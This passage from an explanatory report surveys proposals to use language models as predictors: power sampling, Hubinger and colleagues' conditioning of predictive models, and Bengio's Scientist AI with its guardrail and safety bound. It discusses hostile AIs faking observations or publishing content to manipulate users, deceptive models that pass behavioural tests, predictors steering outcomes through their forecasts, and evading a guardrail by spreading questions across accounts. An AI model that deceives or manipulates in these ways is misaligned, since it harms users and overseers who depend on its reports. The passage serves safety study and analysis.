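The experiments so far gave the program a score, a picture or a safety limit to aim for. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to improve a language model's answers without any such target. They used base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained further to do tasks well. That further training often uses reinforcement learning, with a reward for each answer that an automatic checker marks correct.

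One method makes probable answers more probable by raising the probability of each complete answer to a power and then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. With a power of 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely as that other answer.

A simpler and much more common method, low-temperature sampling, does this separately for each word. The difference can matter. Suppose a solution to a maths problem can begin by factorising or by expanding. Factorising leads to one complete answer, with probability 0.4. Expanding leads to three different answers, each with probability 0.2.

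| First step | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature, power 4 | Whole answers, power 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorise | 40% | 16% | 84% |
| Expand | 60% | 84% | 16% |

Low-temperature sampling favours expanding because it is the more probable first step, while sampling whole answers favours factorising because it leads to the most probable complete answer. The second method therefore looks ahead, even though the model only predicts text. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) describes later work that makes this more exact by expressing the probability of each next word as its low-temperature probability multiplied by a factor for the quality of the possible continuations.

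Nobody can list every possible answer to a long problem, so Karan and Du approximate the result by repeated rewriting:

1. The model writes a block of text.
2. The program picks a random point in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares the probabilities of the old and new versions and decides which to keep.
4. After a set number of rewrites, the model adds another block and the process starts again.

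If the model writes the new versions in its ordinary way and the power is 4, the program always keeps a version that is more probable than the old one. It keeps a version that is half as probable only one time in eight. Occasionally accepting a worse version prevents the program from getting stuck on the first fairly good answer.

Karan and Du tested their method, which uses extra computation instead of further training, with three small models on maths problems, programming tasks and difficult science questions. They report that it nearly matched reinforcement learning on maths and sometimes did better on other tasks. The reinforcement learning had used maths problems, which put it at a disadvantage on programming. They also found that their method gave more varied answers over repeated attempts than the trained models did. If these results hold generally, a developer who leaves out training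 on tasks can't assume that the model will be poor at them, because a user with enough computing power may be able to get answers similar to a trained model's from the predictor.

The method takes a lot of computation, though. With 16 blocks and ten rewrites for each, the model writes about 43 times as much text as it would for a single answer. *Power-SMC* (2026) calls the resulting delay impractical for deployed systems and presents a version that works on many texts in parallel. This version was 7 to 40 times faster, and at least as accurate in 13 of 16 comparisons.

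A later test was less encouraging. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied the method to a newer small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on problems from AIME, a difficult American maths competition. On the 2025 problems, it raised the success rate from 9.6 per cent with standard sampling to 13.8 per cent. But always choosing the most probable next word, which takes far less computation, achieved 13.3 per cent. On 90 older problems, the method did no better than standard sampling. Across the tests, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12 to 22 per cent, and the share ending in repetition from 7 to 13 per cent.

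The repetition may occur because another repetition is easy to predict once a text has repeated a sentence several times, so a program searching for probable text tends to keep it. The method has no information about whether an answer is right, so it relies on correct answers being more probable than wrong ones. That is less likely to be true of problems the model can rarely solve.

### What models lose when they learn to act

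Turning a predictor into an agent can also make it worse at predicting. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared base models with models further trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. The RLHF models were much better at benchmarks and at writing long texts, but worse at predicting the next word of an arbitrary document.

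The researchers suggest that this is because a model that has to write a long, coherent answer benefits from settling on something like an outline, which they call an implicit blueprint, and sticking to it. A model that predicts other people's writing has to allow for all the directions they might take, while an assistant only has to choose one. For example, if a forum post begins "My landlord says", the next words could be about rent or noise, and a good predictor gives some probability to each.

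Karan and Du discuss studies from 2025 that found a related narrowing. Models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than base models on the first attempt, but base models solved more with many attempts at each problem. The training seemed to favor solutions that the base model was already likely to produce and to make less common ones rarer.

These findings partly support the distinction between predictors and agents, since a chatbot trained to be helpful may be a poor substitute for a model trained only to predict if a developer wants forecasts of what people will write or do. But they don't rule out turning a predictor into an agent. A program can search a base model's forecasts without retraining the model, and the combined system can then act while the model predicts as well as before.

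### What the successful conversions needed

Every success with a robot or a game depended on someone expressing the goal in a form that a program could compare with a forecast. In *V-JEPA 2*, that form was a picture. Someone can easily photograph a cup on the correct side of a table, but nobody can photograph a cure for cancer in advance, and nobody has written a formal specification for one.

The program also needed a list of the available actions and what each one changed directly. Game controls and the movements of a robot arm are easy to list. When Madapathi's network had to produce its own description of the system, the planner did worse than planners with no causal structure. An action such as "win the minister's support" would be even harder to specify, because it is itself a goal that needs a plan.

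Finally, the predictor needed data that covered the task. Random games were enough for Key-to-Door because about 3 per cent of them succeeded, but random movement around the ring gave the predictor almost nothing to copy. V-JEPA 2 still needed a small amount of robot data despite its million hours of video.

*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) gives a weather simulator as an example of a good predictor that contains no planner. According to the paper, acting well also takes exploration, a specified reward, attention to safety and a search method, and a system with accurate forecasts can still fail at any of these. Researchers could supply the missing parts for a game or a robot arm with modest work. If a task had no clear measure of success, no list of actions and no record of anyone coming close, the user would have to do much of the planning before the forecasts became useful.

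## A proposal to use AI only as a predictor of human work

The planners in the last section needed a goal that a program could check and a list of actions to choose from. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) proposes a way to get plans and research out of a predictor without supplying either. The user asks the AI what capable people would write if they had worked on the problem, so the predicted people do the planning. The paper assumes claim 1 and tries to make use of it. The forecast may contain a plan or a year of research, which is what the user wants, but the proposal restricts whose work the AI predicts.

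In their paper, Evan Hubinger, Adam Jermyn, Johannes Treutlein, Rubi Hudson and Kate Woolverton mostly discuss AI safety research, which they think is hard enough to reveal the main difficulties. They expect the same difficulties with any equally demanding task.

### From a prompt to a world

A language model's "camera" is the process that turns events into training text. Something happens, somebody writes about it online, a program copies the page, and the developers decide whether to keep it. A model that predicts this text well has to reflect each of these stages to some degree. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that imitating one writer at a time would be enough, because what people write depends on what is happening around them. They expect a model to represent a writer's surroundings in more detail than distant events.

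A prompt then counts as something the camera has recorded. The model infers which states of the world would probably have produced the recording, then predicts from them what else the camera would show. The paper uses Hubinger himself as an example. Suppose the prompt is a report that he is moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wants to go home to his family. But he grew up in the Bay Area, so a better-informed model might infer that there has been an earthquake. Having inferred different states of the world, the two models would continue the same prompt differently.

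This kind of inference can also skip over time. In the paper's example, the user supplies an observation of a researcher starting a project and asks for an observation of the outcome a year later:

1. The user enters the opening, such as a dated research plan.
2. The model infers what sort of researcher, with what colleagues and equipment, would write such a plan.
3. It predicts how the work would develop over the year, although no camera records most of this.
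4. It outputs the report that the camera would probably show at the end.

The user gets the report without waiting a year, but only if the model can predict what the researcher would have discovered. A weak model might predict the title and acknowledgements correctly but get the results wrong. Hubinger and colleagues accept that conditioning can only bring out abilities the model already has.

They tried a small version on GPT-3.5, then a current OpenAI model. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there is no single solution. This is a reasonable forecast, since most articles with that title would not contain a full solution. When they added the words "ARC Technical Report", which suggest a specialist research group, it wrote an introduction to a supposed full solution. The extra words changed which document the model was predicting, but there is no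 sign that they brought it closer to a solution.

The user can condition the model only on things that a camera could record. In the example of the diamond in the vault, the user can condition on a picture of the diamond, which a thief could fake, but not on the diamond being there. Similarly, if the user enters a web page that calls a researcher honest, the model's prediction will take into account every world in which that page might exist, including those in which the researcher wrote it to deceive people.

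Some of the resulting misunderstandings are merely inconvenient. The model might take a page titled "The Definitive Alignment Textbook" for an April Fools' joke, so the user may have to add that the page was also online on other days and that newspapers reported on it. The model might also take a very unlikely text for a prompt that someone wrote for an AI, and continue writing the prompt. If the user asks for an article from 2050, the model may predict an article written today that pretends to come from 2050. In the paper's tests, a GPT-3.5 model often judged newspaper articles to be fake when they carried dates after 2022, even if it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. Its judgements were erratic, though, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. The paper suggests labelling all training text with its true date and web address, so that a user can put a future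 date in the label.

### When the predicted author is an AI

The authors worry most about the danger of asking for excellent work. AIs write some of the text on the internet, and if they are better than people at a task, excellent work is more likely to come from an AI.

Suppose people write 99 per cent of the texts on some subject and AIs write 1 per cent. One human text in 10,000 is as good as the user wants, compared with one AI text in ten. Out of a million texts, people wrote 990,000, of which 99 are good enough, and AIs wrote 10,000, of which 1,000 are. If the user asks for a text this good, there is therefore a 1,000/1,099 chance, or about 91 per cent, that an AI wrote it. The next table uses made-up rates to show how this chance changes as the user asks for better texts.

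| Human texts that are good enough | AI texts that are good enough | Probability that the author is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 4 | 20% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5 | 67% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 20 | 99.8% |

There are 99 human texts for every AI text, so a text that is good enough is more likely to be an AI's only if AI texts are more than 99 times as likely as human ones to be good enough. In the same way, Bayes' rule made a very punctual traveller more likely to be one of the rare helicopter passengers. Hubinger and colleagues give chess as an example. In 1990, the best explanation for an exceptionally strong game would have been exceptional human players, but by 2022 such a game almost certainly came from a computer.

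They also found a hint of the problem in an actual model. A version of GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI and credited it at the end to "an AI writer". When they asked about the author at the beginning of the text instead, it answered "Sophia". One article is weak evidence, and OpenAI had trained this version to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI.

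Not every AI author is dangerous. If one in 20 of the AI authors in the example wanted to manipulate readers, the user would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting a text from such an author. But a hostile AI could raise that chance by publishing the sort of work that people ask predictors for. The paper gives the example of an AI that posts a "solution" to the alignment problem so that predictors run earlier will show it to their users. This AI needn't exist yet, since a model can predict one without having seen it.

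The predictor's own ability limits how well it can imitate a hostile superintelligence. Hubinger and colleagues reply that nobody should trust a person who was doing their best to act like one, even with only human intelligence. For most of the paper, they assume that reading a hostile superintelligence's predicted output would always be fatal. That is a cautious assumption for designing safeguards, but it probably overstates the danger from a weak predictor, which could produce only weak manipulation.

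The danger also makes the proposal somewhat circular. Predicting future research is dangerous if hostile AIs are likely to exist by then and fairly safe if they are unlikely to, but in that case people were already fairly safe. The authors conclude that conditioning reduces the overall risk only if users can steer the model away from predicting the work of AI authors.

### The remedies and their weaknesses

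Most of the remedies in the paper try to change a number in this calculation.

The most direct approach is to ask for a human author. Suppose that every human text carries a human byline and that one AI text in 20 falsely carries one. Adding a human byline to the request leaves 99 human texts and 50 AI texts in the example, so the probability of an AI author falls from 91 to 34 per cent. With the rates in the table's last row, it falls only from 99.8 to 96 per cent. A byline is also only an observation, and an AI that wanted to deceive readers would always use a human one.

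Developers could instead remove all AI-written text from the training data, hoping the model learns to predict a camera that never records any. Hubinger and colleagues see several weaknesses in this. If some AI text slips through, the data no longer match such a camera. Even with clean data, nobody can be sure what the model will learn about how the camera works. And a hostile AI could persuade people to write what it wanted, so its text would reach the camera under a genuine human name.

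Asking the model to predict work from an earlier date helps because fewer authors were AIs then. If AIs wrote only one text in 100,000, the probability of an AI author in the main example would fall from 91 to about 1 per cent. But if people at that date were also ten times less likely to produce work of the requested quality, it would rise to about 9 per cent. To do this properly, developers would have to train the model only on old data, which would leave them with less data and probably a weaker model. If they train it on everything and merely ask about the past, the model has information that contradicts the request. For example, a model trained on data up to 2022 has ample evidence that there was no nuclear war in 2020. If a user describes one, the model may predict fiction, or a world in which somebody has tampered with the records.

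Users could also describe a world in which nobody can build advanced AI. The proposal's examples are an earthquake that destroys chip factories, a severe solar flare, and a nuclear war that leaves enough researchers alive to keep working for a long time. These events don't have to be desirable, because the user only needs to read what the AI predicts the survivors would write. This lowers the chance that someone in that world later builds a hostile AI, but it can't rule out one that already exists and is faking the news.

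That possibility limits how unlikely a request can safely be. Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in 1,000 to a hostile superintelligence that already exists and would fake whatever the user describes. Without such an AI, the described events have a probability of one in 10,000. In ten million possible worlds, about 10,000 contain the AI, and in about 1,000 of the others the events happen naturally. The chance that the user is reading the AI's work is again about 91 per cent. If the user adds a disaster with a probability of one in 100, only about ten natural worlds remain, and the chance rises to 99.9 per cent. These figures assume that the AI can anticipate and fake everything, which the authors consider an exaggeration. The calculation also depends on the model's probabilities, which may differ from the user's. A user may think a nuclear war fairly likely, while a model that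 is better at predicting international politics gives it almost no chance.

Shortening the predicted period has a similar drawback. Nobody is likely to build a superintelligence within a week, but human researchers are also unlikely to solve a hard problem in that time.

If excluding AIs is too difficult, the user could describe a world whose AIs are likely to be safe, for example because every large developer has adopted a careful design. But the user has to know which design to name, and a user who knew that could build it. The prediction might still be useful because the user can describe better cooperation and more thorough testing than the real world offers. However, if the model predicts that the design would fail, a report that it succeeded becomes evidence of a mistake or deception.

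Splitting the task keeps each requested result plausible as human work. Ten predicted teams could each spend a month on a different part of a problem, instead of one team spending ten months on all of it. This only suits problems whose parts people can solve separately. The user can't feed one team's results to the next, because a month's research that appears overnight looks less like human work than research that took a month. Each extra run also adds to the risk of predicting a hostile author's work. If each run has an independent 1 per cent chance of a hostile author, 100 runs have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. The risk grows more slowly if the runs tend to be safe or unsafe together, for instance because they all depend on whether hostile AIs are possible.

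The user could also ask the model how to condition it safely. Human researchers are more likely to work that out than to solve the whole alignment problem, so the request is less suspicious, but the user still needs a reason to trust the first answer. The predicted researchers might also conclude that no safe method exists. The paper offers little hope for another option, accepting work written by AIs but only in the form of proofs that a computer can check, mainly because nobody can state most useful questions in that form.

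The remaining remedy is to ask for less. The user would list increasingly unlikely requests, measure the quality of the answers, and stop when it no longer improves, because going further adds risk without any benefit. For example, a user whose model can write nothing better than the top 1 per cent of human work should ask for work at that level. The table gives this request a 20 per cent chance of an AI author, compared with 91 per cent for a request for something better. With this remedy, the user gives up anything that no group of people could produce.

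If the model gives some probability to its training data coming from a simulation, no description of the world helps, because anything the user describes could also happen in a simulation, and whoever ran it could decide what happened next. The authors expect that solving this would take a different kind of training, or tools for inspecting what happens inside the model. They also worry that forecasts could change the events they predict, and conclude that the safest worlds to ask about contain no powerful AIs of any kind.

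### Planning as well as the best people could

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a user can get long-term plans from a predictor by predicting people, since people make such plans too. Their ceiling for this approach, which they call "max human", is any task that a group of highly capable people could complete under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. Below this ceiling, an agent has no advantage in planning if the predictor is accurate enough.

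A predictor's output could be much better than the work of the writers in its training data. A model trained only to copy a set of people can't be expected to exceed them, but a predictor might forecast what a better team would write if the user's description makes such a team likely. As a more modest use, the authors suggest predicting the work of a single researcher who has slept well and is in a good mood every day. They think this would be valuable because researchers do much better work on their best days than on their worst.

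The predicted people also have an easier job than real ones, because they only have to find the answer. The user can use their research even if they have no way to use it themselves, as might be true of survivors of a nuclear war.

The authors see one serious weakness in using a model as a predictor rather than as an agent. A model often does better if it writes out its reasoning, which requires dividing the problem into steps. A person would choose steps that suit people, but a model might be quick at recalling a thousand papers and unreliable at keeping track of a long calculation, so it would do better with different steps. Predicting how a person would work therefore wastes some of the model's ability. The user could ask it to predict a person with the model's unusual strengths, but that description would seem to fit an AI better than a person.

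These arguments make claim 1 more plausible for tasks that people could do, but they bear less on claim 2. The user has to choose observations that identify a good team, rule out jokes and forgeries, and are likely enough to be safe. There is no established way to check which world a plan came from, though the plan itself may be easy to read.

### Users who take less care

Training a large model is expensive, but trying a new prompt costs almost nothing, so one team's careful conditioning does little about what others do with similar models. Hubinger and colleagues think an accident could happen without recklessness. Someone on the team that built the model might ask it about their future great-grandchildren, or about share prices in the year they plan to retire. Both questions are about a distant future, which may contain powerful AIs.

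Misuse is a problem even if the model predicts only human work. Someone could ask it to predict the weapons that engineers would design in a long war, and people can design terrible weapons without an AI's help. The proposal was not meant to make harmful content harder to get, so it relies on developers to control who can use the model and what they ask.

The authors also worry that developers will turn the predictor into an agent. They say this may only require training a model to take actions whose predicted outcomes a predicted human approves of. Hudson (2024), in *The Case for Predictive Models*, says that a scaffold that generates actions and evaluates their outcomes would be enough, and expects superhuman predictors and superhuman agents to arrive together by default. This is claim 3, made by people who want to use predictors for safety, but neither work tests it. A predicted human's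 approval could serve as the goal for many more kinds of tasks than the pictures that guided the robot arms, although the program might then find futures that only look good to that person.

For these reasons, the authors say a careful team would have to act quickly. Someone else may build a dangerous AI first if the team asks its model for too little, but asking for too much may lead the model to start predicting such an AI.

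### Whether tuned models are still predictors

The proposal assumes a model that predicts text, but developers train most chatbots further, using rewards. If the trained model is no longer a predictor, choosing the right observation may not control what it does. The 2023 paper calls the more hopeful view, that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works like a very complicated prompt, the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis".

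Some mathematics supports this view. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions. Hubinger and colleagues cite a result by Korbak and colleagues that, if training with this penalty runs to completion, the probability of a text x becomes proportional to

p(x) × e^(r(x)/β)

where p(x) is its original probability, r(x) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. This is Bayes' rule with the reward as evidence, much like Levine's imaginary observations. Suppose that an unhelpful answer originally has a probability of 0.9 and earns no reward, while a helpful one has a probability of 0.1 and earns 1. With β = 0.5, the helpful answer's probability rises to 45 per cent. With β = 0.1 it is almost 100 per cent. In both cases, the tuned model still makes the original model's predictions, given some extra evidence.

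Training in practice stops before this limit. Tuned models also tend to give a narrower range of answers, which the formula doesn't predict for answers that earn equal rewards. Li and colleagues found that such models predict ordinary documents worse, but this doesn't settle the matter. A model that had in effect received the evidence "a helpful assistant wrote this" would also predict an angry forum post badly.

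Hubinger and colleagues describe how tuning might turn a predictor into something else. To predict a helpful person, a model needs machinery for planning as that person would. Further training could connect this machinery directly to the output and discard the rest, because training no longer rewards predicting other people. Mixing ordinary prediction back into the training should make this less likely. Even if the model remains a predictor, the developers may not know what they have conditioned it on. A reward for helpful answers is equally consistent with conditioning on "a helpful AI wrote this" and on "an AI pretending to be helpful wrote this".

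Critics have also questioned whether prediction is as simple a goal as the paper suggests. In an online exchange with Hubinger, one critic asked why "the developers collected the text in exactly this way" should be simpler to represent than "people rated the answers in exactly this way". The paper partly anticipates this objection, saying that the chance of training a deceptive agent may depend on how simply a model can represent its camera. It recommends collecting data as straightforwardly as possible.

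A commenter on Hudson's post raised the more practical objection that conditioning is better than ordinary tuning only if the user understands which world a prompt leads to. Someone who tries prompts until the answers look good is selecting answers by their appearance, as reinforcement learning does, and loses the advantage. The commenter thought that this understanding would be hard to get, and that models might perform much worse if they inferred that an AI was writing. As an example, the commenter imagined that a fully tuned GPT-6 could speed up safety research tenfold, while conditioning alone would need a GPT-8 to do the same. Everyone would then have to wait for the larger model, which would also be more dangerous.

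Hudson largely agreed that conditioning current models has little advantage as a safe way to get useful information, but argued that developers will build larger models anyway. Problems such as faked observations will then matter more, and tuning with rewards will also become riskier, because a more capable model might deceive the people who train it. The proposal is therefore meant for future models, and a good result with today's models would not show that it works with larger ones.

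### The proposal since 2023

In April 2024, Hudson wrote that few people had taken up the paper's ideas and that even its authors had mostly moved on to other work. Hudson still wanted to use predictors, but relied less on imagined worlds. People could score their own plans by asking a predictor what each would lead to, which avoids the question of who wrote the plan.

Hubinger returned to the subject in late 2025 in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. He thinks events have largely confirmed the 2023 argument about training on prediction alone, and he still expects such training to produce "a predictor, not an agent". He now puts the chance that it would lead to catastrophe at 1 to 5 per cent, down from 5 to 10 per cent at the beginning of 2024. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because tests of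 behaviour can't rule out a deceptive model that acts like a predictor, as the 2023 paper points out.

His answer about tuned models depends on how much tuning they receive. He thinks a small amount of reinforcement learning brings out a character that the predictor could already imitate, and that models were still largely in this state when he wrote. A large amount, on tasks such as running a business for months, could produce an agent with long-term goals of its own. In early 2024 he gave this a 20 to 25 per cent chance of being catastrophic, and it is still the danger that worries him most.

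Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. A chatbot's user is then talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing. Anthropic's shorter account of this work, *The persona selection model*, gives the example of its chatbot Claude telling employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie. This makes sense as a prediction of what a friendly colleague would write. If the account is right, tuned models are still predictors in an important sense, but they predict an AI assistant, and the 2023 paper had advised against asking a model to predict an AI.

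Hubinger's essay imagines that training can select a character based on the AIs of fiction or one based on the model's best guess about a real superintelligence. Either might be well or badly disposed towards people. A weak model plays the superintelligence badly, so training with rewards favours the fictional kind. As models improve, the superintelligent characters earn more reward, and training begins to favour them instead. The developers' reward for better work thus makes a superintelligent character more likely, much as the user's request for better work made an AI author more likely in the 2023 calculation, and it does so even if no user ever asks for anything unusual.

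The essay's recommended research directions do not include predicting human researchers in imagined worlds. A related recommendation is to make good characters more common in the model's predictions before developers start rewarding it. Hubinger points to an experiment in which researchers trained a model on invented documents about a type of AI with certain faults. They then rewarded it for some of the faults, and it developed the others too. He hopes the same method would work with virtues, so that developers could reward the virtues they can check and get the rest without testing for them.

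## A proposal to allow only factual questions: the Scientist AI

Hubinger and colleagues hoped to get useful work from a predictor by choosing whose writing it predicts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true, whoever might write it. He and his colleagues proposed this "Scientist AI" in February 2025, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and his non-profit LawZero is now developing it. Fornasiere and colleagues published a non-technical overview in March 2026. Bengio and colleagues published a mathematical argument for the design's safety in June and revised it in July.

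The overview suggests letting the public ask this system only factual questions. This is the most detailed proposal for such a restriction, which critics say fails because factual answers can be converted into plans or code. Yet in an April 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio explained how to turn the same predictor into an agent, which he thought would stay safe. The way the predictor works explains how both ideas can belong to one proposal.

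### Separating what people say from what is true

LawZero plans to rewrite the training text before the predictor learns from it, a step it calls contextualization. Most sentences become records of what a source said and when. For example, "the Earth constantly accelerates upwards" becomes "The Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards", which is true even though the claim itself is false. Only measurements, proven theorems and the outputs of programs appear as plain facts.

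The predictor then learns to explain the records. To explain why someone claimed X, it has to estimate the probability that X is true. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a bridge is closed. A local driver will post that it is closed with probability 0.9 if it is, and 0.05 if it isn't. One such post raises the probability of closure to 67 per cent, and a second driver's independent post raises it to 97 per cent. But if the second driver merely copied the first, the probability should stay at 67 per cent. The text is the same in both cases, two posts saying "closed", but a model that looks for explanations instead of only imitating text has a reason to account for where the second post came from.

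A separate component generates possible explanations, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. If the question is whether a conjecture is true, this component might generate a sketch of a proof. Fornasiere and colleagues think the component needn't be as trustworthy as the predictor, because a misleading argument does little harm if the predictor assesses it neutrally.

Users could then ask whether the diamond is still in the vault instead of what the camera will show. This helps only if the predictor has learned what "the diamond is in the vault" means. Its training data includes many verified facts about mathematics and programs but hardly any about politics or psychology, so it has to generalize the meaning of "is true" from the first group of subjects to the second. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, could imagine this going well or failing completely. Bengio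 replied that a predictor with too little evidence would give probabilities far from 0 and 1, as an honest system should.

It would be worse if the predictor confidently treated "X is true" as "most experts would say X", since the two nearly always agree. Bengio and colleagues argue that facts explain more of the data than such substitutes do, because a single fact can account for what many people say in many places. They list this as an assumption that developers should test. They also accept that a predictor might have beliefs it can't express in words, which no question would reveal.

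### Training without feedback from consequences

Labelling the text doesn't stop a predictor from choosing its answers for their effects. Suppose developers train two versions of a share-price predictor, and both fit the old data equally well. They try each version for a month and keep the one with the more accurate forecasts. If its forecasts were more accurate because investors acted on them, the developers have unintentionally selected it for its influence.

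The Scientist AI's training therefore has to be consequence-invariant. Developers may use only a fixed set of past records, and may not reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what its answers cause. This rules out both reinforcement learning from results in the world and the month's trial. The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. If an answer has an effect, developers can add that effect to the records for a later training run. A company that kept its popular versions and withdrew the unpopular ones would break the rule, so it may be hard to follow in a competitive market.

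Bengio and colleagues also define the property mathematically. They consider swaps of future outcomes that change neither the past nor the predictor's starting assumptions, such as exchanging heads and tails for a coin that someone will toss next year. The training must treat a predictor and its swapped version alike, so it can't favour one merely because heads would be better for someone.

The main example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a line at each moment. People react to the forecast in a way that makes the chance of a step to the right equal the probability the predictor announces, as long as that probability is between one quarter and three quarters. Any forecast in this range is accurate once announced, so the predictor can steer the marker and still be accurate.

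A consequence-invariant predictor has to treat left and right as mirror images. If it gives a 60 per cent chance of a step to the right when the marker is at +3, it must give 40 per cent at −3. It can't steer the marker to +5 from everywhere, because that would require announcing more than 50 per cent at both +3 and −3. But it can steer the marker towards 0 by announcing 40 per cent at +3 and 60 per cent at −3. The protection therefore depends on whether the target differs from its mirror image, and the paper doesn't analyse how often real targets do.

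The paper proves that the ideal predictor has this property. An actual predictor makes uneven mistakes, so the requirement applies to its training, not to every answer. The requirement is also hard to check from the outside. The paper leaves open exactly how the mathematical definition relates to the simpler rule about rewards.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A neutrally trained predictor still needs a way to answer when its answer will affect the outcome, a problem researchers call performative prediction. Suppose a bank's true chance of failure is 5 per cent if the predictor announces a chance below 20 per cent, but 90 per cent if it announces 20 per cent or more, because that announcement starts a bank run.

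The Scientist AI handles it by treating the answer as an intervention. The question "Will the bank fail?" becomes "Will the bank fail if the system announces q?", which has a definite answer for each q. The scaffold then looks for an announcement that remains correct after people have reacted to it:

q = P(the bank fails | do(announce q))

Here 5 per cent and 90 per cent both qualify. In other cases no announcement does. Suppose the real chance of a jam on a motorway is 80 per cent, but falls to 10 per cent if the forecast chance is at least 50 per cent, because drivers then avoid the motorway. The scaffold can then only look for the smallest error, so it would announce slightly less than 50 per cent and be wrong by about 30 percentage points.

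When several announcements would be correct, something has to choose between them. Fornasiere and colleagues suggested choosing without regard to the consequences, for example by taking the answer that commits to the least about the future. The July paper also lets the scaffold choose the safer answer, if its criteria are explicit and auditable. The scaffold could announce 5 per cent because the bank would then probably survive. The scaffold and predictor together would then be an agent, even though the predictor alone isn't. The advantage is that the preference for saving banks is written in code that people can read.

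All this depends on answering the "if the system announces" questions accurately, which the March overview calls an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest training the predictor on small artificial cases in which forecasts visibly change what happens.

### The guardrail

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise that probability by more than a limit chosen by the designers, who also describe the harm in ordinary language. If the description is ambiguous, the predictor should give some weight to each reading, so the scaffold is more likely to withhold an answer that is dangerous under one of them.

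The rule compares odds, so it can block an answer that adds less risk than one it allows. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 multiplies the odds by about ten. One that raises it from 50 to 51 per cent multiplies them by only 1.04, although it adds about 11 times as much probability. A guardrail that allowed the odds to rise by up to 10 per cent would block the first answer and allow the second.

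Answers that are each harmless can also be dangerous together. A user who reconstructs a text from thousands of yes-or-no facts gets almost nothing dangerous from any one of them. But if each of 1,000 answers raised the odds of harm by 0.9 per cent, and the increases compounded, the odds would rise almost 8,000-fold. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a series of individually acceptable answers could have a larger effect. They let the guardrail take past questions into account, and suggest giving the whole series a risk budget, with each answer using part of it. Their safety argument assumes that the total risk stays within an acceptable limit, but this would have to be demonstrated in a working system. That would be harder if a user spread the questions over several accounts.

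### A bound on the chance of a dangerous predictor

Even with neutral training, chance might produce a predictor whose mistakes happen to serve some harmful end. The paper's main theorem limits the probability of this. It counts a predictor as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a chosen harm above a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. The theorem states that, at every stage of training,

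chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both terms depend on sorting all the networks that random initialisation could produce into bands by how far their predictions are from the ideal ones. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C_bad is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. If at most one in a billion predictors in each band is dangerous before training, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

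The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C_bad times its initial share, which was at most R_shell. Every trained predictor belongs to some band, so the same limit applies to all of them together. The difficult part is showing that C_bad and R_shell are small, and nobody can currently calculate either.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The ideal predictor is consequence-invariant | Proved |
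| If training multiplies the dangerous share by at most C_bad, the bound holds | Proved |
| R_shell is small | Argued |
| C_bad is small | Argued |
| Factual statements keep their intended meaning in every subject | Assumed, with informal arguments |
| The ideal predictor's answers, taken together, stay within the risk limit | Assumed |

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. They suppose that seriously harming 100 users would take 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in total. If one predictor in 100 would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make them all.

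The paper presents this figure only as an illustration, and real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A predictor that wrongly classified some manipulative way of talking as harmless might make all 10,000 mistakes for that one reason. The share of dangerous predictors could then be closer to one in 100. R_shell includes such cases by definition, so the theorem still holds, but it may be far less reassuring than the example suggests.

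Bengio gave 80,000 Hours a simpler version of the argument, that a randomly initialised network can do very little evil. This is surely true of typical random networks, which can't do anything difficult, but R_shell also covers the extremely rare ones that happen to predict as well as a trained network, and these could be capable of much more. Researchers can't find out how many of these rare networks are dangerous by generating random networks, because they would almost never get one that predicts this well. The paper acknowledges that its argument needs the stronger claim, about the rare networks.

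The argument that C_bad is small relies on consequence invariance. If training doesn't reward harmful effects, it can favour dangerous predictors only by accident, for instance because they share a feature it rewards for other reasons. The paper proposes training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar accuracy. Finding many would refute the argument, but it could still be wrong if the search found none.

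The theorem leaves out a good deal:

- people who use an honest predictor to cause harm
- agents built on top of the predictor
- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power
- training data that somebody has chosen in order to make the predictor cause harm
- questions and documents written to trick the system
- several predictors that affect one another.

It also assumes that developers train the predictor from scratch. Bengio said in the interview that adapting an existing language model would be much cheaper and would probably work, but without the guarantee. He expected training a full-scale model from scratch to cost billions of dollars. LawZero plans to start with small models, and the July paper contains no experiments, so the evidence for the design is still almost entirely theoretical.

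### Fact mode and the expert chemist

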